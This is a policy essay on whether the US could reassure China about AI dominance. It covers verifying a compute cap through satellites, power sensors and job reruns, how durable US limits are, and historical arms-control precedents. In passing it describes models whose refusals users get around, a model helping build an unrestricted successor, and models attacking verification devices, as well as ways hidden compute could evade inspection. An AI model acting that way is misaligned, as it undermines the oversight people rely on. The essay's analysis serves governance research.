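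The type shift problem remains even if the penalty is large enough for today's leaders. Let *q* be the chance that a restrained government later turns aggressive. In the model, the rival holds off from war only if *q* is no more than the cost of war divided by the cost of being dominated. If those costs are 10 and 100, the rival will tolerate a chance of up to 10 per cent. American politics may make it hard to promise even a chance that low. Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data* (2026) describes work by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, who found that public polarisation in the United States undermines foreign trust whichever party is in control. The survey covered American reliability, including on nuclear weapons, but not AI.

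Reassurance is easier when the rival is uncertain, which Patell and Guest think is the realistic case. A rival may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it to destroy anyone. Suppose Beijing sees a 40 per cent chance that Washington would misuse dominance. If Beijing is certain that the United States will achieve dominance, Washington has to bring that figure down to 10 per cent to prevent a war. But if Beijing sees only an even chance that dominance is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get there first, the overall danger is already 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), and a modest reassurance would keep it below the threshold. If the rival expects to catch up later, the promise also has to last only until then.

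For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since each would probably be too weak alone:

- **Rules for the models.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave.
- **People and oversight.** Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand fuller reports on covert action and secret weapons programmes.
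- **Military policy.** The Pentagon could adopt a policy against first strikes with weapons derived from AI.
- **Diplomacy.** Regular talks could renew the assurances and show Washington whether its rivals believed them.

Some of these could backfire by suggesting that the United States was close to building such weapons. Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative ideas, such as weapons that can fire only in response to an attack and systems that automatically lock important American assets after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

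US developers would reassure China most completely by making domination impossible, for instance by building models that could not or would not help with it. Developers can't yet do this reliably, since users still find ways around a model's refusals. A model might also help invent a weapon through work that looks harmless, or help build a successor that lacks its restrictions.

An aggressive government that incurs the sunk costs in the model can still get everything it wanted, whereas capping its own companies' AI development makes it less likely to reach dominance first. A long, strict cap would therefore deprive an aggressive government of much of what it wanted, and could be good evidence that a government adopting one isn't pursuing containment. A short cap might only delay an aggressive government, since six months at half speed would leave most of a seven-month lead intact.

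Chinese officials reportedly fear how Washington might use the models it already has. The measures that Patell and Guest propose come closer to addressing that fear than a cap would, although they would leave American developers free to race.

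## Whether China could check the limits and expect them to last

A cap could be very expensive for American companies and still give Beijing little evidence of sincerity if the companies could break it in secret or the next president could drop it. Chinese officials would want a way to check that developers were complying and a reason to expect them to continue.

### What Beijing could see from outside

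Much of the evidence would be public. Chinese lawyers could read the law's definitions, penalties and exemptions. If a regulator sued a developer for breaking the cap, anyone could read most of the filings. American lawsuits over other matters also reveal a good deal. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI made many of the company's internal emails public. Employees talk to reporters, and shareholders could sue a listed company for lying to them about its training runs. China has nothing as open as American courts and newspapers, so an outsider can probably check an American limit more easily than a Chinese one.

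Public records are incomplete, though. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. Beijing would see only what was published and would have to rely on California for the rest. It also couldn't tell from a lack of lawsuits whether every company had complied or no one had checked.

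Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the practical lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site that size needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a small building. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

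Sales records and company documents give some information about who owns AI chips and where they are. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. They can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is trying to conceal them, though intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can.

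Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what the chips inside were doing.

### Checking one compute cap

Suppose Congress banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. That falls within the range of the four proposed agreements for which Koopmanschap and Barten list a cap, which run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain how one country could check another's compliance with such a cap. In outline:

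1. **Find the chips.** Developers declare how many AI chips they have and where. Inspectors visit, count them and install cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed.
2. **Set aside small sites.** Inspectors ignore buildings with too few chips to matter. This is riskier than it sounds, because several sites of about 5,000 chips may be able to share one training run.
3. **Log the work.** At every other site, the operator records what each group of chips did and when.
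4. **Test the log.** Inspectors pick some of the recorded jobs and run parts of them again on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results.
5. **Add up what is left.** The operator shows that the chip-hours nobody has verified are too few for a banned run.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed. A company with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and inspectors would have to account for at least 87 per cent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. A company with a million H100s could hide the same run in 1.3 per cent of its chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 per cent.

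Spot checks make this easier. If a false entry covers a share *f* of the log and inspectors rerun the work in *n* equal blocks chosen at random, their chance of hitting the false part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 95 per cent chance of catching the run would take 22 checks at the smaller company and about 230 at the larger one. These figures hold only if a rerun always exposes a false entry, which nobody can yet guarantee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool such reruns as an open problem.

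The log doesn't cover chips that the company never declared. At full speed, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the cap in about four months, and one with 100,000 could do so in 12 days.

The cap would also get harder to check over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, Congress would have to lower the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations within about four years to keep restricting the same abilities. A thousand chips can perform that many operations in 12 days, and a satellite can't reliably identify a building that holds a thousand chips.

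A cap on research would be better aimed than a crude cap on operations, but Beijing would find it harder to check. Larsen and Dean would limit the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, so an inspector would have to judge the purpose of each job. IFP says that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only when it is meant to improve alignment, for example, "may be impossible to verify in principle".

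### Which tools are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying. They wrote that the technical methods could probably be evaded until research advanced considerably.

| Method | What it could show | State of the method in late 2026 |
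|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | In use |
| Chip counts and cameras | Where declared chips are | Possible now, with access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret runs or sites | Need little preparation, but may miss a small, loyal group |
| Power sensors | Whether a chip is training a model | Good laboratory results |
| Network taps and reruns | Whether the log is true | Designs and prototypes |
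| Cryptographic proofs | Which model gave an answer | Early systems, still costly at scale |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Years away, and may need new chips |

Power sensors have produced encouraging results this year. Training repeats the same cycle, adjusting the model at the end of each one, and this gives the chip's power use a recognisable rhythm. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces from a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They could distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models their classifier had not seen. Their probe sat outside the chip, so it did not rely on the chip's own readings, which an operator can fake.

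In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examined a harder case. The researchers recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU, and in some recordings they hid periods of training inside the declared work of answering users. This is closer to what an inspector would face, since a cheat would probably mix banned training with permitted work.

But measuring the power use of one chip on a bench is very different from measuring that of a building with 100,000. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a meter for a whole site would pick up after power supplies and any energy storage have altered the signal. IFP calls it an open question whether power readings could still detect training if an operator deliberately disguised it.

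Other research examines how two rivals could rerun jobs without trusting each other's computers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design in which taps record the network traffic in an existing data centre. Each side then reruns the declared work on its own trusted machines, and the two sides compare results under controlled conditions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device for capturing all of a cluster's traffic, but does not cover undeclared computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic way to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, which could help show that a data centre was running only approved models.

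Checking that chips only run existing models would suit a ban on all training better than a cap. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that it is technically harder to confirm that training stayed below a ceiling. She still warns against putting most of the effort into the easier task, because that would leave no way to let some training continue.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on device for existing chips in under two years. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expected verification of data centres to be possible "within a few years" if governments made a serious effort. There has been little sign of such an effort. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side. On 1 December 2026 David (in Somerville), a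 self-described non-expert, concluded in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were still not ready to deploy. An agreement to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Beijing would face the same problem if it wanted firm proof of an American cap now.

### Whose inspectors Beijing would believe

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. They would be much better than nothing. METR, the evaluator he names, published an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in August, so American evaluators do investigate matters that embarrass American companies. But METR is American, and it would work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Chinese officials would therefore have less reason to believe an evaluator who reported compliance than one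 who reported a violation.

US government backing might not make verification tools more credible to China. IFP wants the US government to lead a consortium that develops these tools. It concedes that this could make foreign governments trust them less, but thinks speed probably matters more. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, instead stresses research that both countries can trust from the start. Chips raise the same problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia denied. The same officials would be unlikely to believe a reassuring message from a security feature inside an Nvidia chip.

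Chinese inspectors who wanted to check a cap for themselves would have to enter American data centres, count chips, read meters and choose which jobs to rerun. They would also need to visit American companies' sites in other countries, but they would not need to take a copy of any model.

Americans would object that the visits would be ideal cover for espionage. IFP says well-resourced states can already steal model weights, and that no commercial AI data centre comes close to the highest security standard. It also acknowledges a trade-off between making a site verifiable and making it secure, because spies, disloyal staff or even the models running there could attack each added device. The objection is strong because a stolen model could wipe out the American lead, a far greater loss than most of the proposed limits would cause.

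Some methods of inspection would reveal less to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both sides have examined and that release only the result of a check. Scher and Thiergart favor a simpler method for sites that only run models. Inspectors would check that each group of, say, 128 chips has fast links within the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data needed for a big training run. Inspectors would have to see the cables but wouldn't need to see any code.

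Inspectors from neutral countries would be another compromise. Singapore and Kenya both have national AI institutes, whose staff might alarm Washington less than Chinese officials would. If the United States had adopted a limit on its own, it could start with neutral inspectors and see whether Beijing found them credible. A conditional deal would need more than neutral inspectors, because China would be giving something up based on their findings.

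### How easily Americans could undo a limit

Company pledges are the easiest to drop. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

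On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that omitted the commitment. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the changes drew on lessons from more than two years of use. According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. By 8 July the current version was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

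Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run when its revised policy didn't require it to, but Beijing can't plan around voluntary restraint. The reason the company gave in February, that nobody slows down while rivals keep going, is what the Chinese sceptic Ma Jihua would have predicted, and it is a fair argument for a law that binds all the developers.

Presidents can cancel executive orders just as quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. His administration began collecting the information in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September, but never finalised it, as IFP notes. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

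| Form of limit | What it takes to undo it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A decision by the company | Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after 29 months |
| Executive order | The president's signature | Biden's order lasted under 15 months |
| State law | A vote in the state, or a federal law overriding it | The House voted in May 2025 to block state AI rules for ten years; the Senate refused |
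| Federal statute | A new law, or a president who won't enforce it | Trump repeatedly suspended enforcement of the 2024 TikTok law |
| Treaty | Usually a few months' notice from the president | The US left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 |

A federal statute is much harder to undo. Repeal takes a majority in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But an administration can decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended the reprieve several times. Chinese officials know that case well. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states sue developers that break a cap, so that enforcement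 wouldn't depend on one administration.

A treaty is harder to make than a statute because it needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. But it can be easier to leave, since presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without another Senate vote. The most durable arrangement would probably be a treaty and a federal law that would still bind American companies if a president withdrew from the treaty.

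How long Beijing needs the limits to last depends on what it has given in return. If the United States capped its own developers and repealed the cap two years later, China would have lost little and might have gained two years. If China had slowed its companies to match, it would want enough warning to restart them. Repealing a statute would give that warning because it takes months of public argument, but a refusal to enforce the statute might not. Even if Beijing trusted the government that passed a cap in 2027, a new president would take office in January 2029, so it would have to allow for the type shift problem, the risk that a later government has different intentions.

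### Military and intelligence exemptions

Governments often leave their armed forces out of AI rules. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. Biden's 2023 executive order left most military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which had a classified annex. An American cap might well leave out the military too, because the Pentagon would resist a limit on its own projects, and members of Congress worried about China would probably agree.

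The exemption would matter more now than it might have a few years ago. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and several developers now have models on classified networks. Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Anthropic tried to keep two restrictions on military use, and the Pentagon banned its products. In April 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the ban, according to a news report cited in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). A Chinese analyst could conclude that a developer that holds back from military work will come under pressure to do more of it.

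Many in China may never have drawn a firm line between the companies and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. If their successors do the same, they will see a cap on "commercial" models as a limit on only part of a single American programme.

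Exempting the US government's own models, including military ones, would weaken both messages that a cap might send. A model that escapes human control is dangerous whoever owns it, so the exemption would make Washington seem less afraid of that danger than it claimed. China also has the most reason to fear military models, so exempting them would do nothing to suggest that Washington had given up on containment.

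The United States could apply the cap to defence work without opening everything to inspection. Large training runs, even secret ones, need large data centres, and satellites can find most of those. Washington could declare how many chips each classified site held and fit the site with network links too slow for large training runs. Inspectors could check the links before any secret material arrived, but they would have no good way to know whether somebody rewired the building afterwards. Limits on AI inside weapons would be even harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to any detailed inspection of these systems, because they are mobile and militaries guard them closely.

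Without such an arrangement, a president could get around the cap while it remained law. The government could hire a developer to train a larger model as a defence project, on chips the law did not cover, and Beijing might not find out until the model was in use.

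## What one-sided restraint between rivals has achieved before

Governments have several times given up a weapon or a kind of test before a rival agreed to do the same. One such step led to a treaty within eight weeks. The most recent American step, a 2022 promise not to blow up satellites with missiles, led China to accuse the United States of hypocrisy.

*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compares three cases and warns against generalising from them. The table adds four more, but seven cases are still too few to prove a rule.

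| Who and when | Restraint | Military cost | Could the rival check it? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 1963 | No nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Low | Yes | Signed a treaty in August |
| China, since 1964 | No first use of nuclear weapons | Low at first | No | The US never matched it |
| US, November 1969 | No biological weapons | Low | Partly | Signed a ban in 1972 and secretly broke it |
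| Soviet Union, August 1985 | No nuclear tests | Disputed | Mostly | Kept testing |
| US, September 1991 | Far fewer short-range nuclear weapons | Low | Only in part | Announced similar cuts in eight days |
| US, October 1992 | A legal halt to nuclear tests | Moderate | Mostly | Russia kept its own halt; China stopped in 1996 |
| US, April 2022 | No destructive missile tests against satellites | Very low | Yes | China and Russia voted against it |

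### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The promise took effect at once and needed no Soviet signature.

The United States gave up little by making this promise, because it had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could keep testing underground. American officials also kept the option of resuming atmospheric tests. According to U.S. State Department records, officials met eight days after the speech and made decisions on overseas atmospheric tests and on improving a Pacific test site. Moscow could check the promise from a distance, because explosions in the air spread fallout that other countries can detect.

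Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, but he said so the day after negotiators had initialled a treaty, when he had good reason to be gracious. The treaty, signed on 5 August, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

The negotiation that led to this result may have been coming anyway, and Kennedy's pledge may have helped it along. Admirers of Osgood's method of small, announced concessions often credit the speech, but according to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev had already accepted a proposal for high-level talks in Moscow, and Kennedy used the speech to announce them. On 2 July Khrushchev offered a ban that left out underground tests, which avoided the long quarrel over inspections.

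China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve the monopoly of the countries that had. It tested its own first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. China's complaint was self-interested, but it had some merit. The two superpowers made underground tests routine, and the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, concludes that the treaty helped them develop new weapons.

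### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence, apparently without discussing it with Moscow first. The US Army had run extensive trials and thought it could mount a large attack with them, but the president's science advisers considered the weapons slow, unpredictable and hard to store. The stockpile was small, and the United States kept its chemical and nuclear weapons.

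Historians disagree about Nixon's motives for renouncing biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill point to protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and to fears that more countries would acquire biological weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finds it plausible that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that the weapons were useless. American trials had suggested the opposite, so if that was his aim, the renunciation was partly a deception.

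Washington made an unusual effort to prove that it was giving up biological weapons. It publicised the destruction of its stocks, which began in 1971, and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted weapons laboratory. A Russian scholar later told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans whatever they did. Soviet diplomats were more flexible, and by August 1970 American officials saw signs that Moscow would accept a separate ban on biological weapons. The two governments published identical draft treaties a year later. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and did not provide for inspectors.

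The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and built a huge secret weapons programme, partly inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists who defected or who spoke up after the Soviet collapse. The National Defense University notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. We therefore can't tell from their accounts whether Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too.

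### Gorbachev's unanswered moratorium

Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to all Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985, less than five months after he became leader. He renewed the halt several times, and it lasted about 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during that time.

President Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would stop the Americans from catching up. Soviet modernisation had slowed, while the United States was developing new missiles and a missile defence system. Some officials remembered that Khrushchev had declared a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. When Gorbachev extended his own moratorium in August 1986, analysts at FBIS (1986), the American agency that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought he was appealing mainly to Reagan's Western critics.

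Gorbachev tried to answer the objection about cheating. In December 1985 he offered to admit American inspectors if Washington joined the testing halt, and Time reported that the administration suddenly began listening. The next summer he let private American scientists set up seismometers near his main test site. But Reagan had concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons, so American officials could have refused even if they believed everything Gorbachev told them.

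The halt may have done some good later. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to wear down Western distrust. Talks on testing resumed in 1986, the two countries measured each other's explosions in 1988, and two older treaties came into force in 1990. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in an annex to the same study, gives Washington more of the credit because it answered with a practical offer. Washington had invited Soviet experts to measure an American test with any instruments they thought necessary, according to a December 1985 statement (Reagan Library, 1985). Soviet foreign policy was changing in so many ways by then that nobody can isolate the halt's effect.

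### The cuts of autumn 1991

The fastest response to one-sided restraint came in 1991. On 27 September President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from ships and take its bombers off alert, whatever Moscow did. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October.

Bush gave up little that his armed forces wanted. The Navy already hoped to get rid of some of the weapons, and the Gulf War had shown how effective precise conventional bombs could be. The cuts also saved money in both countries. One Soviet official estimated the Soviet savings at about 11 billion roubles.

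Some of the restraint was easy to see. The day after the speech, crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at all 11 bases (Koch, 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). But neither side could count the other's short-range warheads. *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* (Corin) classes the promises as politically binding and impossible to verify. American officials have since accused Russia of failing to complete its cuts, and no treaty limits these weapons today.

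Bush acted largely because a failed coup in August had made him worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, argue that Moscow had a similar fear, especially about weapons in the Caucasus and Central Asia. Bidgood and Revill consider this unclear and give more weight to the Soviet economic crisis. They add that many senior Soviet officials doubted the American offer was genuine until others persuaded them. On either account, Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to make the cuts.

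### A halt that Congress made law

Gorbachev's October package also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests. This time, members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill for a matching halt, and a version of it became law on 2 October 1992.

The 1992 US law restricting nuclear tests is probably the closest precedent for a binding limit on AI developers. It began as unilateral restraint, stopping tests for nine months and then allowing a small number. From the end of September 1996, it banned tests on the condition that no other country tested.

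China did not follow at first. It tested in October 1993, but President Clinton kept the American halt in place. China kept testing until July 1996, then declared its own moratorium and signed a global test ban that September. By then, negotiations on the ban had put heavy pressure on Beijing, so China's halt can't be credited to the American law alone. China also finished the tests it wanted before it stopped. A country that is behind may accept a limit only after it has caught up enough to tolerate it. The United States had already conducted more than 1,000 tests, so it was in a position to wait.

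### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from the Earth's surface at satellites. These tests scatter debris that can stay in orbit for decades. The White House's announcement, *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022), called such tests "reckless and irresponsible" and named Russia's 2021 test and China's 2007 test, but no American ones.

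The pledge largely formalized what the United States had been doing since 2008, according to *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift* (Panda and Silverstein, 2022). It left Washington free to fire the same missiles at simulated targets and to develop other weapons against satellites. Americans also depend heavily on satellites, so they had much to gain from less debris. Compliance was easy to check. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties".

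China answered the next day. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on April 19, 2022* (2022) records his reply that the United States had carried out the first such test and the most since. He asked why it did not also promise never to use these weapons, or stop testing the kinds that attack from aircraft or from orbit. He accused Washington of "expanding unilateral military superiority in the name of arms control". At the same briefing he rejected an American report that China had broken its own moratorium on nuclear tests.

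China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, was a little milder in May. He welcomed any step that truly prevented an arms race in space but objected that the pledge left out the development, deployment and use of weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *China warns US against attempts to dominate outer space*. The Chinese military's newspaper was harsher, claiming that the Americans had already tested enough and now wanted to "strengthen themselves and weaken others", Liu reports in *China's military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*. Reagan had made much the same claim about Gorbachev's moratorium.

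These critics objected that the United States would gain an advantage, but none of them denied that debris was dangerous. The military newspaper even complained that American tests had seriously damaged the space environment. The Chinese government could agree that debris was a real hazard and still see the American promise as a way of holding China back, and it could easily see a limit on AI the same way.

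Beijing also had a rival plan to defend, a treaty on space weapons that it and Russia had proposed in 2008. Washington suspected that the treaty was meant to curb American technology. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all countries to give up destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and China voted against (SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*). Zhao thinks that Beijing and Moscow now resist a sensible measure more if Washington proposes it, and he would let countries in the Global South take the lead.

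The pledge has never become a statute, as the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* noted in October 2026. By then the competition had moved to weapons in orbit, which the pledge didn't cover and which Wang had asked about the day after Harris spoke. In September the US Space Force confirmed that it had put weapons in orbit for the first time, according to CNA's *China urges US to 'stop preparing for war in outer space'* (2026). In late October China tested a weapon fired from a satellite, its first test of that kind, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026).

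China's only known destructive missile test against a satellite was in 2007, long before the pledge, so its restraint since the pledge is no evidence that the pledge worked.

### China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first

China has made its own one-sided promise for much longer. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, it declared that it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. China gave up very little at the time, since attacking either superpower with a handful of bombs would have been suicidal. The promise became more believable because China kept a small arsenal for decades and stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles.

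Many American officials and analysts still doubt China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of US nuclear forces, told senators that the promise had large loopholes. Sceptics question whether China would keep it after a conventional attack on its nuclear missiles, or while losing a war over Taiwan. They also point to the growth of China's arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated at just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. A larger arsenal doesn't break the promise, but it makes first use a more realistic option, so China's earlier conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do now.

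Inspections can't verify a promise about what a government would do in a war. For 62 years China has kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but no other country has used one in that time either. An if-then requirement for AI would likewise go untested until a model reached the danger level that triggers it.

Russia exchanged a no-first-use promise with China in 1994. The United States has never made one, partly because it has long reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first to defend its allies. Zhao wants Washington to question Beijing about its promise rather than dismiss it. He would ask, for example, whether a threat or a demonstration shot counts as first use, and how China would reassure American allies who fear that a matching US promise would embolden China. Chinese officials who have watched Americans dismiss their pledge for decades may feel little obligation to trust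 an American one.

### What the successes had in common

The outcomes best fit the explanation that one-sided restraint works when the rival leader already wants a deal. Khrushchev had agreed to talks before Kennedy spoke, and Gorbachev had signed a major arms treaty with Bush two months before the 1991 cuts. By contrast, Reagan wanted arms agreements but not a test ban, and China in 2022 wanted a different treaty. The explanation is slightly circular, because the best evidence that a leader wanted a deal is often that he made one.

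Every American step was easier to take because it gave up little of military value, and this probably made the steps of 1963 and 1991 easier to match. But low military value did not guarantee a response, since Beijing rejected the satellite pledge, which gave up the least. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse, yet the quickest response in their study followed cuts that saved money.

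The evidence on whether visible compliance helps is also mixed. In 1991 Moscow matched US nuclear cuts that it could not verify, but Beijing rejected a pledge that could be checked by radar. Visibility seems to have mattered more for keeping agreements than for starting them. The superpowers largely kept to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which each could monitor from outside the other's territory, whereas the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, for most of two decades.

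Some advice about how to announce restraint is based on little evidence. Bidgood and Revill recommend telling a rival privately first, because Gorbachev made his announcement public a day after his letter to Reagan, and Reagan's officials took that as a sign of propaganda. But Bush told Gorbachev only hours before announcing his own move on television, and he got a better reception, it seems mainly because the two men already trusted each other.

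Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, especially as nearly all of the favourable ones were present together in 1991. Researchers also tend to choose episodes that produced results, so a full count of one-sided gestures would probably include more failures. Some restraint lasts without a deal. India and Pakistan have no treaty with each other on nuclear testing, but neither has tested since 1998, despite repeated crises.

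### Where AI is different

Governments owned the weapons in all of these cases. Bush could stand down his bombers in a day, but companies own the most capable American models, so Washington would need a law to limit them. The 1991 cuts also saved money, whereas a cap on AI would lose revenue from paying customers, so it would be a costlier signal than most of the precedents.

AI is also changing much faster. Bidgood and Revill suggest that restraint is more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off and both sides have reached a similar stage. Neither is true of AI. A compute cap would need revising every few years, whereas a ban on atmospheric tests still meant the same thing 30 years later. If Congress set a capability cap just above the best American models, Beijing could repeat its 2022 complaint that the Americans had finished their tests. That complaint would be harder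 to make about a cap that left Chinese companies room to catch up, which is roughly how the American halt of 1992 worked.

AI software is easier to hide than a nuclear test, so the nearest comparison is biological weapons, where a laboratory that makes them can look much like one that makes vaccines. Christopher Park, in another annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, warns that greater openness about such work may not produce greater confidence. Data centres are just as ambiguous, but satellites can find the large ones, so AI is probably easier to monitor than biological weapons and harder to monitor than nuclear tests.

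Fallout and satellite debris endanger the country that produces them, as a runaway AI model would. Within weeks, the Soviet Union joined a ban on nuclear tests that spread fallout, but China voted against a ban on anti-satellite tests that scatter debris.
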